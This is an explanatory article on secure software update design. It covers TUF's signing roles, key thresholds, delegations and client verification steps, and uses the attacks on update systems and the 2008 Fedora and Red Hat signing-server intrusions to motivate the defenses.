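# Secure Software Update Frameworks: TUF, Uptane and Rollback Protection

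## What an updater must guarantee, and why one signature is not enough

A software updater replaces programs on a machine with newer versions. It checks a server for available versions, downloads what the machine lacks, verifies the files and installs them. Package managers such as APT, on the Linux distributions Debian and Ubuntu, do this for almost everything on the system. Library managers do it for the components that programmers build on, and applications such as the Firefox browser have their own updaters. The server holds a repository of software, and because one server rarely suffices for millions of machines, universities, companies and volunteers run copies of it, called mirrors. Package managers install software with full administrative rights, so anyone who can make one install a file of their choosing controls the machine.

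Work on The Update Framework (TUF) began in late 2009 in response to earlier attacks, and Uptane later adapted it to vehicles. Both are designed to keep updaters safe even after an attacker has stolen some of the publisher's keys. The problem takes another form when an AI system writes the updates.

### Hashes, signatures and keys

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so the hash identifies the file. *RHSA-2008:0855* (2008), a security advisory from the Linux company Red Hat, lists a SHA-256 hash for each file of an update. A user who got the file from any source can recompute its hash and compare it with the one listed.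 This check is only as reliable as the list, and an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the list too.

A digital signature protects the list. The publisher generates a pair of keys, keeps the private (signing) key secret, and ships the public key with the updater. It uses the private key to compute a signature for a file. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the file, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the private key. *A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) examined Linux repositories in which a small file of "root metadata" holds the hashes of larger package metadata files, which in turn hold the hashes of the packages. One signature on the root metadata therefore covers all of these files.

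Signed files that list the current software and its hashes are called update metadata. *Mercury* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos, 2017) gives a sample for Django, a Python web framework. It contains the hashes of the packages Django-1.7 and Django-1.8, the metadata file's version number (2), an expiry date (21 March 2015), a signature, and an identifier for the signing key.

A valid signature shows only that someone able to use the private key signed exactly these bytes at some time. It does not show when they were signed, whether the publisher still recommends the file, whether the file belongs with the others on offer, or whether the signer was the key's rightful owner.

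### Content, timeliness and repository state

*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010), the paper that introduced TUF, identifies three kinds of information that an updater must authenticate. The first is the content of updates. If the client (the machine being updated, or the updater running on it) cannot authenticate that content, an attacker can answer a download request with malicious software and the client will install it. The second is timeliness, meaning information about which updates are available now. If the client cannot authenticate this, an attacker can hide a security fix and exploit the unrepaired flaw. The third is the repository state, the set of files that a repository offers at a given moment. If the client cannot check that its files come from the same state, an attacker can give it a combination that the publisher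 never released or tested.

Four attacks on timeliness and consistency recur throughout the literature. One is the *rollback attack*, which The Update Framework's *Security* page defines as presenting files older than those the client has already seen. Suppose version 5 of a mail server fixed a hole in version 4, and the client already has a record of version 5. The attacker offers version 4 with its genuine signature, the client installs it, and the attacker exploits the hole. An updater can refuse to replace an installed program with an older one, and most package managers did so by 2008. Kuppusamy and colleagues point out that this check does not help with a program the user has yet to install, because there is no installed version to compare.

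In a *freeze attack*, the attacker replays an old response. Suppose a client checks for updates on Monday and receives a signed response that correctly lists version 4 as the latest. Version 5 comes out on Tuesday, but the attacker keeps replaying Monday's signed response, so the client continues to report that it is up to date.

A *mix-and-match attack* (Samuel and colleagues called it a metadata inconsistency attack) combines files from different dates. Suppose a repository held program A 1.0 with library B 1.0 in March, and A 2.0 with B 2.0 in April. An attacker could serve A 2.0 with B 1.0. Both files are authentic, but the repository never offered them together, and B 1.0 may have a known flaw.

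A *fast-forward attack* uses the client's own rollback protection to block genuine updates. Suppose an attacker who controls the key that signs the list of current versions uses it to claim that Django's metadata is at version 1,000,000, when it is really at version 2. The client records the false number, so when the developers publish version 3, it rejects the update as a rollback. It will reject every later genuine update too, until someone repairs the record. Kuppusamy and colleagues described this attack as new in 2017, when they decided to rely on the repository, instead of each developer, to authenticate version numbers. Rollback, freeze and mix-and-match attacks can all succeed against a poorly designed updater with genuine signatures and no stolen key, but a fast-forward attack requires the ability to sign false metadata.

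No updater can guarantee that an update arrives, because someone who controls the client's connection can cut it. The specification of The Update Framework accounts for this limit by requiring that the attack not install anything wrong and that the client detect that it cannot update.

### The package managers of 2008

Cappos and colleagues tested how well ten package managers met these requirements: the eight most popular on Linux, the BSD ports system, and Stork, their own research system. They assumed an attacker in the position of a mirror operator, who could answer a client's requests with any file and had outdated packages with known vulnerabilities, but held no signing key.

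All ten were vulnerable to freeze attacks and to "endless data" attacks, in which the server answers a request with a stream that never stops. YUM, the package manager of Fedora and Red Hat, kept writing such a stream until the disk was full and then exited without an error message. Any further damage depended on which files were signed.

| Signature in common use on | Package managers | What a malicious mirror could get installed |
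|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pacman, ports, Slaktool | Any software the attacker wrote |
| Each package | YUM, urpmi | Any outdated signed package, alongside the one the user asked for |
| Package metadata | Portage, Stork | Portage: outdated packages from different dates. Stork: outdated packages from one date |
| Root metadata | APT, APT-RPM, YaST | Outdated packages from one date |

YUM and urpmi were vulnerable even when packages were signed, because they read each package's dependencies from an unsigned file and never compared them with the copy inside the signed package. A mirror could therefore list an old, flawed package as a dependency of any program, and the client would install both.

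To test whether an attacker could get control of a mirror, the researchers invented a company, Lockdown Hosting, with its own website and a fictitious administrator. They rented a server for $200 a month and applied to run official mirrors for Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora, CentOS and openSUSE. All five distributions accepted. Military and government computers were among the clients that began using the mirrors. Fedora's system also let a mirror's operator direct clients in a given range of internet addresses to use only that mirror, so an attacker could have targeted a particular country or organisation.

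The number of victims is an estimate because the mirrors served only correct files. The researchers logged requests to their CentOS mirror for 13 days and collected a year of release history for its packages (58,165 versions of 3,020 packages). They then assumed that the attacker could exploit 25 randomly chosen outdated versions and counted the clients that would have installed one. For a package manager that let the mirror mix packages from different dates, they estimated about 900 compromised clients over the 13 days, around a quarter of the figure for the weakest designs. The estimate fell below 500 when the mirror had to serve packages from a single date. Overall, they estimated that an attacker could compromise 150 to 1,500 clients a week for $50.

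These numbers are rough, with errors in both directions. The log did not distinguish first installations from updates, and replaying old files works only on a first installation, so the figures for the better package managers are upper bounds. However, a real attacker would look for vulnerabilities in popular packages rather than choose packages at random. The estimate also leaves out precautions that some distributions added to those in their package managers. SUSE Linux Enterprise, which ran its own mirrors over encrypted connections, was not exposed to the attacks at all. The most important finding for design does not depend on the exact counts. APT and YaST verified a signature over the whole repository, but a mirror with no key could still give their users old, vulnerable packages. Clients can prevent this by checking that the date on the root metadata never goes backwards and by refusing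 the metadata after an expiry date. With both checks, the researchers' estimate for a malicious mirror was zero.

### Fedora and Red Hat, August 2008

That repair still depends on a single key. Two months before the study appeared, intruders broke into machines that signed software for two large Linux distributions.

According to the Fedora project's final report, *An update on the Fedora August 2008 intrusion* (Frields, 2009), someone copied an administrator's private key for SSH, the standard program for remote login, from a computer outside the project. The key had no passphrase. On 12 August the intruder used it to enter a server where staff signed packages, and installed altered versions of OpenSSH and the packaging tool RPM. These could have captured the signing key's passphrase the next time an administrator typed it, but nobody did. The last signing session had taken place hours earlier,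 and about twenty minutes after the intruder installed the altered RPM, a scheduled job failed and alerted the administrators.

Ten days later, Frields (2008) reported in *Infrastructure report, 2008-08-22 UTC 1200* that Fedora had no definitive evidence that the key had been compromised, but would replace it anyway because many third-party mirrors carried its packages. Samuel and colleagues later listed the episode as a signing key compromise, which goes further than Fedora's findings. Their criticism of the recovery still holds, because Fedora delivered the new key in a package signed with the old one. Anyone who had stolen the old key could have delivered their own key the same way.

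The intruder got further at Red Hat. Red Hat's *OpenSSH blacklist script* (2008) records that the intruder got a small number of OpenSSH packages signed, for versions 4 and 5 of Red Hat Enterprise Linux. The public vulnerability record, which the security company Tenable reproduces in *CVE-2008-3844*, states that the packages were signed with a legitimate Red Hat key and contained a Trojan horse, a hidden malicious change. Samuel and colleagues write that Red Hat believed the key was safe because it sat in custom hardware and extracting it required physical access. But the intruder did not need to extract the key, because the hardware signed the packages.

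The packages never went out through Red Hat's own distribution network, and as of 27 August nobody knew of copies circulating elsewhere, so the incident seems to have harmed no users. But a machine that received one of these packages could not have told it from a real one by its signature. Red Hat published corrected packages and a script that checked a system's packages against a list of the tampered ones, but administrators had to download and run the script themselves. Samuel and colleagues note that there was no secure way to revoke clients' trust in either the key or the malicious packages it had signed.

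A 2010 survey of software updaters found that every system using signed files accepted a single key's signature. To ensure that updates were current, updaters relied on an encrypted connection to the server or had no protection. Such a connection has its own weaknesses, since the server's private key sits in the memory of a machine exposed to the public internet, and the client relies on outside certificate authorities to verify the server's identity. One of these authorities, VeriSign, had once issued a certificate in Microsoft's name to an attacker who claimed to work there. The four library managers in the survey, for Python, Perl, PHP and Ruby, authenticated nothing.

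### The threat model of 2010

The 2008 study assumed an attacker with no keys. Samuel and colleagues assume that attackers can compromise at least one of the keys the update system trusts, and can answer the client's requests by running a mirror or diverting its traffic. Attackers may compromise several keys at once or over time. They succeed if the client installs or keeps anything other than the latest version of the software. An attacker who only blocks updates also wants the updater not to notice a problem.

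TUF's designers believe no update system can remain secure against an attacker who can answer update requests and holds every key. They aim to survive the compromise of some keys, so TUF divides the power to sign among several roles with separate keys.

The model also counts the ability to have arbitrary files signed with a key as a compromise of that key, because an update system cannot distinguish it from possession of the key. It assumes that the internal processes a project's administrators use to manage their code and software are secure. Samuel and colleagues consider these processes important for client safety but outside the scope of an update system.

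## Dividing signing power among roles and setting thresholds

A designer who expects thieves to get some of the keys has to decide beforehand how much each key can do. TUF's way of deciding works as a procedure for other update systems too:

1. List everything that a client has to take on trust from the publisher.
2. Assign each item to a role, a named signing responsibility with its own keys and its own kind of metadata.
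3. Choose which roles use an online key, which sits on a connected machine and signs automatically, and which use offline keys, which people keep off the network and use by hand.
4. Set a threshold for each role: the number of different keys, out of those the role lists, that must sign before a client accepts its metadata.
5. Decide which parts of the approving work to hand to other people through delegation.

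### Four responsibilities and their roles

An updater must authenticate the content of updates, their timeliness and the state of the repository. TUF has one role for each of these, and a fourth role for the set of keys trusted to sign them.

The *targets* role signs metadata that lists the path, length and hashes of every file clients may install. It does not sign the files themselves. An optional field can hold other details, such as version numbers or dependencies, which TUF passes to the updater without interpreting them.

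The *snapshot* role, which the 2010 paper calls "release", signs a file listing the current version number of every targets metadata file on the repository. This stops an attacker from serving a mix of targets files from different dates when hundreds of developers each sign their own. The role adds little when one team approves everything, because there is only one targets file.

The *timestamp* role identifies the newest snapshot metadata by signing a very small file that contains the metadata's version and hash. It signs the file again at short intervals so that old copies soon expire.

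The *root* role signs a file that lists the public keys and threshold for each of the four roles, including its own. The publisher ships a copy of this file with the updater, so the client's initial trust does not depend on outside certificate authorities. The root role revokes a stolen key in any role by signing a new file that omits the key.

A client looking for updates follows a chain from the timestamp file to the snapshot file, then to the targets file, and finally to the software. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* gives two reasons for keeping the timestamp and snapshot files separate. First, clients download the timestamp file every time they look for updates, so it has to stay small, while the snapshot file grows with the number of people who sign lists. Samuel and colleagues saw this growth in their prototype for PyPI, the public index of Python packages. When they gave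 each of its more than 8,000 libraries a separate role, the snapshot file was about 1.5 megabytes, or 460 kilobytes compressed. Second, a file that needs a new signature every day or so practically requires an online key, and separate roles let the snapshot key stay offline.

### Which keys to keep online

Samuel and colleagues define a key's risk as the probability that an attacker gets it multiplied by the damage that would follow. They concede that nobody can estimate either factor well, but it is clearer which keys are safer. Keys on offline machines are generally much safer than keys on connected machines, and connected machines that the public cannot reach are much safer than public servers. Designers should therefore use the best-protected keys for the responsibilities whose misuse would do the most damage.

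In TUF, compromised root keys would do the most damage, and administrators need them least often. The timestamp key can do little damage alone, but a machine must use it constantly. The TUF specification recommends keeping all keys offline except those for the timestamp role and an optional role that signs lists of mirrors. It also bars online keys from any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install. Samuel and colleagues advise doing automatic signing on an internal machine and then pushing the finished metadata to the public server.

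Separate roles and thresholds don't help if all the keys are stored in the same place. A small organisation that keeps six keys on one administrator's laptop has little more protection than it would with one key. Samuel and colleagues also point out that roles sharing the same keys give no benefit over a single role.

### What an attacker gains from each theft

The 2010 paper works through the consequences role by role. In each case the attacker holds enough keys to reach the threshold of one or more roles. Two of the outcomes it considers are malicious updates and inconsistent sets, the result of a mix-and-match attack. (A third, the freeze attack, depends on expiry times and comes up later.)

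Root is the only role whose compromise alone allows both outcomes. An attacker who controls it can sign new root metadata that lists their own keys for the other roles, then sign everything else with those keys.

An attacker with only the timestamp keys can delay news of updates, but cannot produce inconsistent sets or malicious updates, because clients still accept only snapshot files that the snapshot role signed. The snapshot keys alone do not allow any of these attacks, because a client accepts only the snapshot file whose hash appears in the genuine timestamp file. An attacker with both roles' keys can produce inconsistent sets by writing a snapshot file that mixes old lists with new ones, but cannot produce malicious updates, since every list still needs a signature from the targets role or one of its delegates.

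Stealing only the targets keys also achieves neither outcome. Suppose the current targets metadata is version 7, and the attacker signs a version 8 that includes malware. The client discards version 8 because the genuine snapshot file still lists version 7. Stealing the timestamp keys as well does not help, because the attacker still cannot alter the snapshot file. Stealing the snapshot keys instead of the timestamp keys also fails, because the genuine timestamp file contains the hash of the genuine snapshot file. Without the root keys, an attacker needs the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys to deliver malicious updates, and can then produce inconsistent sets as well.

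In the 2010 design, the snapshot file contains the hashes of every targets file, which protects against stolen targets keys. The current specification makes those hashes optional, to save space, provided the repository never uses the same version number for two different files. However, an attacker who has stolen the targets keys and can intercept requests can sign a malicious targets file with the same version number as the real one. Without the hashes, a client that has not yet stored the real file cannot tell them apart. A repository that relies on the snapshot role to contain a theft of targets keys should therefore include the hashes.

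Automatic signing weakens the protection much further. On many repositories, a scheduled job notices new targets metadata, adds it to the snapshot file, signs that file, and then signs a new timestamp. An attacker who has the targets keys and can upload to such a repository needs no other keys, because the job will sign the remaining two files. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that the targets role may then have "essentially full responsibility for the content of updates". Keeping the snapshot key in special hardware does not prevent this, just as Red Hat's hardware did not stop an intruder from getting packages signed in 2008.

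Keeping the snapshot key offline restores the barrier, but someone must then check and sign the snapshot file by hand every time a developer publishes anything. This is practical for a project with one release a month, but not for PyPI, whose snapshot file changes with every upload.

Some software removes this barrier by giving several roles the same key. Repository Service for TUF, a program for running TUF repositories, uses a single online key for the targets, snapshot and timestamp roles, according to the *Signing Keys* section of its guide. Anyone who gains the use of that key controls all three roles, which by the 2010 analysis is enough to distribute malicious updates. The root keys stay offline, so the owners can still revoke the online key, but by then clients may have installed the attacker's software.

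### Thresholds

Samuel and colleagues write a role's signing threshold as (t, n), meaning that at least t of its n listed keys must sign, so an attacker with only t − 1 of them cannot produce valid metadata for that role. In TUF, the metadata file carries a list of ordinary signatures, and the client counts how many come from different listed keys. Some cryptographic schemes merge the signatures into one, but they often need an impractical procedure for setting up the keys. TUF's simpler method makes the file a little longer with each extra signature.

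A signing threshold reduces the chance that a thief obtains enough keys to sign. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief has a probability p = 5% of stealing any given key in a year, independently of the others. The chance of losing at least t of n keys is the sum, for every k from t to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k keys from n. With a single key, the chance is 5% a year. With 2-of-3, there are three ways to steal exactly two keys, with a combined probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125%. The theft of all three adds 0.0125%, for a total of about 0.73%. With 3-of-5, the ten ways to steal exactly three keys contribute 0.113% and the remaining cases 0.003%, for a total of about 0.12%.

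Key thefts are not always independent, however. If there is also a 1% chance each year that a single event exposes every key, the risk for 3-of-5 becomes 1% plus 99% of 0.12%, or about 1.1%. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from the shared event, and adding keys does not reduce that part. If five of nine signatures were required, independent thefts would succeed in only 0.003% of years, but the total would still be just over 1%.

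Samuel and colleagues note that faults in key-generating software had on several occasions produced keys weak enough for an attacker to work out quickly, and had affected thousands of keys in use. If all five holders generated their keys with the same faulty program, the threshold would give no protection. The same would be true if one server held several keys, or if one administrator could log in to every holder's machine. Once there are three to five keys, making the holders differ in equipment, software, employer and location therefore improves security more than adding another holder.

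The calculation also assumes that every year starts with a fresh set of keys. In practice, a theft may go unnoticed, so stolen keys can accumulate. If nobody replaces the keys for five years, the chance that a thief has any particular one rises to about 23%, and the chance that thieves have at least three of the five rises to 8%. Replacing keys periodically, which a later section covers, keeps the yearly figure meaningful.

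### Losing keys

A higher threshold makes it harder for thieves to sign, but it can also make it harder for the publisher to sign, because key holders forget passphrases, break devices, change jobs and die. A (t, n) role can no longer sign once it has lost n − t + 1 keys, which is one key under 2-of-2, two under 2-of-3, and three under 3-of-5. In the table, each key has an assumed 5% chance of theft and a separate 5% chance of loss in a year.

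| Threshold | Attacker can sign, independent thefts only | Attacker can sign, with the 1% shared event | Publisher can no longer sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 5% | 5.95% | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 1.25% | 9.75% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 1.72% | 0.73% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.26% | 3.24% | 0.003% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 1.11% | 0.12% |

Requiring every key to sign, as 2-of-2 does, nearly doubles the risk of losing the ability to sign compared with a single key. A low threshold over many keys reduces that risk but makes it easier for an attacker to steal enough keys to sign. A bare majority of an odd number of keys balances the risks of loss and theft, which is one reason 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 are natural choices. Backup copies of a key reduce the chance of loss, but each copy could also be stolen.

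If a publisher loses too many targets keys to meet the threshold, the root role can list new ones. If it loses too many root keys, it can't sign a new list that existing clients will accept, and has to get a new root file to every client some other way. The root role therefore needs the most spare keys as well as the strictest storage.

### Delegation

Approving every file on a large repository is too much work for one small group of key holders, so the targets role can delegate. A delegation is an entry in the targets metadata that lists another role's name, keys, and threshold, and the file paths that role may approve. The paths can contain wildcards, so the pattern `django-*` covers `django-5.0.tgz` but not `flask-3.0.tgz`. A delegated role publishes metadata in the same format as the targets role, and it can delegate further. The client checks a file's path against every delegation in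 the chain. If the Django developers, who control `django-*`, delegate all paths to a contractor, the contractor can still approve only files that match `django-*`.

Delegation limits the damage from a stolen developer key, because the key is valid only for that developer's files. Those files are still at risk if the delegating role's keys are stolen, because that role keeps its own authority and clients check its list before any delegate's. Requiring signatures from two roles adds a barrier, whereas delegation lets either role approve the same file on its own.

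Delegations can overlap. Suppose the targets role delegates `django-*` to the Django developers, who use offline keys, and everything (`*`) to a role that uses the repository's online key, so that new projects can publish immediately. Both roles may then list `django-5.0.tgz` with different hashes. TUF resolves such conflicts by *priority*. The client checks the delegations in the order listed and uses the first entry it finds for the file. If the Django delegation comes first, someone who steals the online key cannot replace the `django-5.0.tgz` that the Django developers list.

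But the thief can invent `django-5.1.tgz`, a release that the developers never made. The developers' list contains no such file, so the client continues to the next delegation and finds the malware. The targets role can prevent this by marking the Django entry as a *terminating* delegation. When a client looking for a matching path reaches that entry, it searches the delegated role and its delegates, then stops, whether or not it has found the file. This protects every name that fits the pattern, whereas priority alone protects only the files that the developers have already listed.

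The rule works only if the client obeys it. According to the security advisory *tough terminating targets role delegations are not respected*, published on Vulners, the TUF client tough did not. On a repository that relied on terminating delegations, this fault would have let an attacker use the same route as the thief in the example.

### Diplomat

Priority and terminating delegations come from research on community repositories, where anyone can upload. In *Diplomat*, Kuppusamy, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2016) looked for a way to let new projects publish immediately while still protecting existing projects from a break-in at the repository.

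The Morning Paper's 2016 summary of *Diplomat* describes four earlier signing arrangements and the weakness of each. In the most common one, the repository signed everything with an online key, so anyone who broke in could sign anything. Some repositories let developers sign their own packages with offline keys, but users had to find out for themselves which key belonged to which developer. Only 4% of PyPI's projects listed a signature, and only 0.7% of users downloaded one in a month of traffic. A repository could also use an online key to delegate each project to its developers, but an intruder could then rewrite the delegations. If it used an offline key instead, an administrator would have to fetch that key dozens of times a day to register new projects.

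Diplomat puts online and offline keys in a fixed order. Its "maximum security" model has three roles under the top-level one:

- The claimed-projects role comes first. It uses offline keys to delegate each project to its own developers, who sign with offline keys of their own. These delegations are terminating.
- The rarely-updated-projects role comes next and is terminating too. Administrators sign these projects' packages themselves, with an offline key.
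- The new-projects role comes last. It uses an online key to delegate each newly created project to its developers.

An intruder who takes over the repository gets only the online key, which ranks below the others and can affect only the newest projects, those that neither of the higher roles covers. Every few weeks, administrators move the new projects into the claimed role and sign the result with the offline key, which protects them too. Developers of rarely updated projects, however, have to wait for an administrator before a new release appears. A "legacy" model avoids the wait by letting the repository use an online key to sign for projects without developer keys, but those projects then remain exposed in a break-in. The Python and Docker repositories both wanted this option for developers who did not wish to sign.

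To estimate the benefit, the researchers took PyPI's request log for 21 March to 19 April 2014 and supposed that an attacker had controlled the repository and all its online keys undetected for the whole month. They counted a user as vulnerable if that user downloaded at least one package the attacker could have altered. Under the maximum security model, fewer than 1% of users would have been vulnerable. If only the most popular 1% of projects (406 projects) had signed their own packages, 73% of users would have been safe. If the top 10% had signed, 96% would have been safe.

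These percentages come from replaying a log, and they assume that the developers sign. In 2014 hardly any did, so the figure for the top 1% is more useful for planning, because a repository can protect most of its users by persuading a few hundred teams to sign. The count covers only alterations to packages that people were already downloading. It excludes thefts of a developer's own key and users whom an intruder might lure to a new project. Kuppusamy and colleagues reported in 2016 that Docker, LEAP and Flynn already used Diplomat, and that the Python, Ruby, Haskell, OCaml and CoreOS projects were integrating it.

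### Key policies in practice

Samuel and colleagues recommend key counts for small organisations. One key is enough for the timestamp role and usually for the snapshot role, because an attacker who compromises only one of these roles can do little damage. The root and targets roles should have signature thresholds, which can be as low as 2-of-2. Each key should be on a separate system under a different password. Key types and the software that generates the keys should vary, although in 2010 their own program supported only RSA. The reference implementation now supports three key types.

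Sigstore is a public service that lets developers sign software under an existing login, such as a Google or GitHub account. It uses TUF to deliver the keys that clients need to check those signatures. Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes a root of trust with five offline keys, of which three must sign to add new top-level keys. The keyholders work in different places and for different organisations. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) introduced the first five keyholders, two of whom worked for Red Hat. With a threshold of three, neither Red Hat nor an attacker who had taken over its systems could have signed alone. The root needs this protection because whoever controls it could impersonate all of Sigstore's services, and its administrators would have no means of recovery.

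According to Sigstore's published signing playbook, each of the five people held a YubiKey, a small hardware device that stores a private key, and three had to sign both the root and the targets metadata. Online keys in Google's cloud signed the snapshot and timestamp files and the delegated roles, one of which covered the keys of npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Before Sigstore accepted a new delegate, the delegate had to sign a one-time value to prove that it held the private key. *Rewriting root signing* (Kukkonen, 2024) describes a later switch to new tooling, so the procedure has changed since. Sigstore's test repository, documented in *root-signing-staging*, keeps the same division between people with hardware keys and an automatic online signer.

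| Policy | Root | Targets | Snapshot | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 advice | Threshold, at least 2-of-2 | Threshold, at least 2-of-2 | One key | One key, automatic |
| Sigstore's playbook | 3-of-5, hardware | 3-of-5, same people and keys | Online key | Online key |
| Repository Service for TUF, example | 2-of-5, offline | Online key | Same online key | Same online key |
| Thomson Reuters, June 2026 | 1-of-1 | 1-of-1, same signer | Online key, 1-of-1 | Online key, 1-of-1 |

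Sigstore's 3-of-5 threshold improves on the 2010 minimum of 2-of-2, mostly because it can survive the loss of two keys rather than none. The key holders had different employers, but they all used devices from one manufacturer, so a flaw in how those devices generate keys could compromise all five keys, whatever the threshold. The playbook also gave the root and targets roles the same five keys. A thief with enough keys to sign for targets could therefore sign for root as well, and the root keys had to be taken out of storage whenever a target changed. Separate targets keys would let the root keys stay locked away for longer, but Sigstore would need to find and organise more holders.

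The last row of the table comes from a status page for Thomson Reuters' TUF repository (Thomson Reuters, 2026). The root and targets roles each need one signature, and the same person provides both. TUF permits this, and its specification allows one key for the whole system, though it describes that as insecure. Whether clients stay protected if a key is stolen therefore depends on the key policy in a repository's root metadata, which a reviewer can read directly.

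## Verifying an update on the client, step by step

Separate roles and thresholds protect a machine only if its updater enforces them. The step numbers below come from section 5 of The Update Framework's specification, which lists the necessary checks. These steps have been stable. *Update TUF threshold information and editor details* (Cappos and Pühringer, 2026) produced version 1.0.34 in January 2026, almost three years after version 1.0.33, and left section 5 unchanged. Morphir's *Tool release metadata v1*, which specifies how a set of open-source developer tools receives updates, builds on version 1.0.36 and handles root updates, expiry and rollback the same way.

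For example, a text editor's updater trusts root 4, timestamp 57, snapshot 41 and targets 12 from earlier updates. The repository now offers timestamp 58, snapshot 42 and targets 13. Targets 13 lists a new release, `editor-3.2.tgz`, with its hash and its length of 5,000,000 bytes. An attacker controls the client's connection and can replace any response.

### The start time and the root file

The client first records the time (step 5.1) and uses it for every expiry check in the cycle. If the cycle starts at 23:55 and snapshot 42, which expires at midnight, arrives at 00:05, the client still accepts it, so a slow connection does not make an update fail halfway. An attacker could slow the connection on purpose to get expired metadata accepted for longer, so a client should also limit how long a cycle may last.

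The client then loads root 4 from its disk (step 5.2). It ignores the expiry date for now, because a machine that has been off for a year has to fetch newer root files before it can check anything else.

Next, the client asks for `5.root.json`, which does not exist in this example, so the client moves on. If it did exist, the client would check that enough holders of both the old and the new root keys had signed it (step 5.3.4), which stops an attacker from introducing their own keys. It would also check that the version number was exactly 5 (step 5.3.5), which stops an attacker from bringing back an older root file with keys the publisher has since revoked. The client would then save root 5 to disk, ask for root 6, and continue until it found no newer root file.

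Only the last root file has to be unexpired. If it has expired, the client stops and reports a possible freeze attack (step 5.3.10). If the publisher has changed the timestamp or snapshot keys, the client deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files (step 5.3.11), so that falsely high version numbers from a fast-forward attack cannot block genuine updates.

An attacker who withholds root 5 can keep the client on root 4 until root 4 expires, which often takes a long time. A draft specification change dated 28 March (The Update Framework, 2026) would have publishers replace the timestamp keys each time they issue a new root file. A client stuck on root 4 would then reject every new timestamp file because it would not recognise the keys. The attacker could replay old timestamp files only until they expired, usually soon.

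### From the timestamp to the file

The client downloads `timestamp.json` and checks that enough of the timestamp keys listed in root 4 signed it (step 5.4.2). This stops anyone without those keys from announcing false versions. The client then checks that the new timestamp version, 58, is higher than the saved one, 57 (step 5.4.3.1), and that the snapshot version listed in the new file, 42, is not lower than the 41 listed in the saved file (step 5.4.3.2). The snapshot comparison makes the client reject a timestamp 58 that points to snapshot 40, even if an attacker signed it with a stolen timestamp key. Finally, the client checks the expiry date, which limits freeze attacks (step 5.4.4), and saves timestamp 58 to disk (step 5.4.5).

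Now suppose the attacker replays timestamp 55. Its signature is genuine and it may not have expired, but the client rejects it at step 5.4.3.1 because 55 is lower than 57. The client discards the file, keeps timestamp 57 on disk, ends the cycle and reports a possible rollback attack.

After accepting timestamp 58, the client downloads `42.snapshot.json`. It compares the file's hash with the one in timestamp 58 (step 5.5.2), verifies the signatures (step 5.5.3), and checks that the version number inside the file is 42 (step 5.5.4). These checks stop an attacker from combining the new timestamp with a different snapshot file.

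In step 5.5.5, the client compares snapshot 42 with the stored snapshot 41. Every targets file listed in snapshot 41 must still appear, with a version number at least as high. If files could go missing, an attacker with the snapshot and timestamp keys could drop a developer's targets file from one snapshot and restore it in the next with an old version number, and the client would have nothing to compare it with. After checking the expiry date (step 5.5.6), the client saves snapshot 42 (step 5.5.7).

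Suppose the attacker wants the client to accept targets 11. Replaying an old snapshot file that listed targets 11 fails at step 5.5.2 because its hash does not match the one in timestamp 58. If the timestamp file contains no hash, the replay fails at step 5.5.4 instead. An attacker who has stolen both the snapshot and timestamp keys can sign a new snapshot 42 that lists targets 11 and a timestamp 58 that matches it. These files pass every check until step 5.5.5, where the client finds that snapshot 41 already listed targets 12, discards the false snapshot and reports the failure. Snapshot 41 stays on disk, but the attacker's timestamp 58 has already replaced timestamp 57.

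In much the same order as before, the client checks the hash of `13.targets.json` (step 5.6.2), its signatures (step 5.6.3), its version number (step 5.6.4) and its expiry date (step 5.6.5), then saves the file (step 5.6.6). It does not need to compare targets 13 with targets 12, because step 5.5.5 has already confirmed that the new snapshot does not lower any version number. If the attacker replays targets 12, the client rejects it at step 5.6.2 because the hash does not match, or at step 5.6.4 if the snapshot file contains no hashes.

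In step 5.6.7 the client searches for the requested file. It checks targets 13 first, then each delegation in order, searching everything beneath one delegation before trying the next. In the example, targets 13 lists `editor-3.2.tgz`, so the search ends there. If another team had signed the file, the client would verify that team's metadata with the keys listed in the delegation.

To keep the search from running forever, the client skips roles it has already visited, since two roles can delegate to each other, and stops after a maximum number of roles. It also ends the search if any metadata file it needs is missing or invalid. If it skipped missing files instead, an attacker could block the Django developers' list in the earlier example of overlapping delegations, and the client would continue to the role with the online key.

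The client then downloads `editor-3.2.tgz`, reading no more than 5,000,000 bytes, and checks the hash (step 5.7.3). If an attacker sends a file one byte longer, some clients may treat the extra byte as an error, while others may hash only the first 5,000,000 bytes. In the second case, if the attacker inserted the byte in the middle, the hash does not match and the client rejects the file. If the byte was at the end, the client has cut it off and is left with the genuine file. The updater gets access to the file only after it has passed these checks.

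### Size limits, counting and order

The client cannot know the size of the next root or timestamp file, so its developers have to set a limit. The specification suggests tens of kilobytes. For other files, the client can use the lengths in metadata it has already verified. Without limits, an attacker could still fill a client's disk with an endless stream of data, as happened to YUM users in 2008. Morphir's specification allows up to 64 KiB for each root or timestamp file, 1 MiB for a snapshot file and 8 MiB for a targets file.

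Clients also limit how many root files they download in one cycle. The TUF specification gives 1,024 as an example, and Morphir uses 32. The developers of python-tuf, TUF's reference implementation in Python, raised their default to 256, according to a change log reproduced by Safety. They were concerned about products whose built-in root file is hard to replace. With a limit of 32, a client that is 100 versions behind needs four cycles to catch up, and it can do so only because it saves each root file as it goes.

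Each key counts only once towards a threshold. If the client counted signatures instead of keys, a thief with one key could meet a three-of-five threshold by including the same signature three times. In the earlier illustration, where each key had a 5% chance of theft in a year, this mistake would raise the chance of a successful forgery from 0.12% to about 23%.

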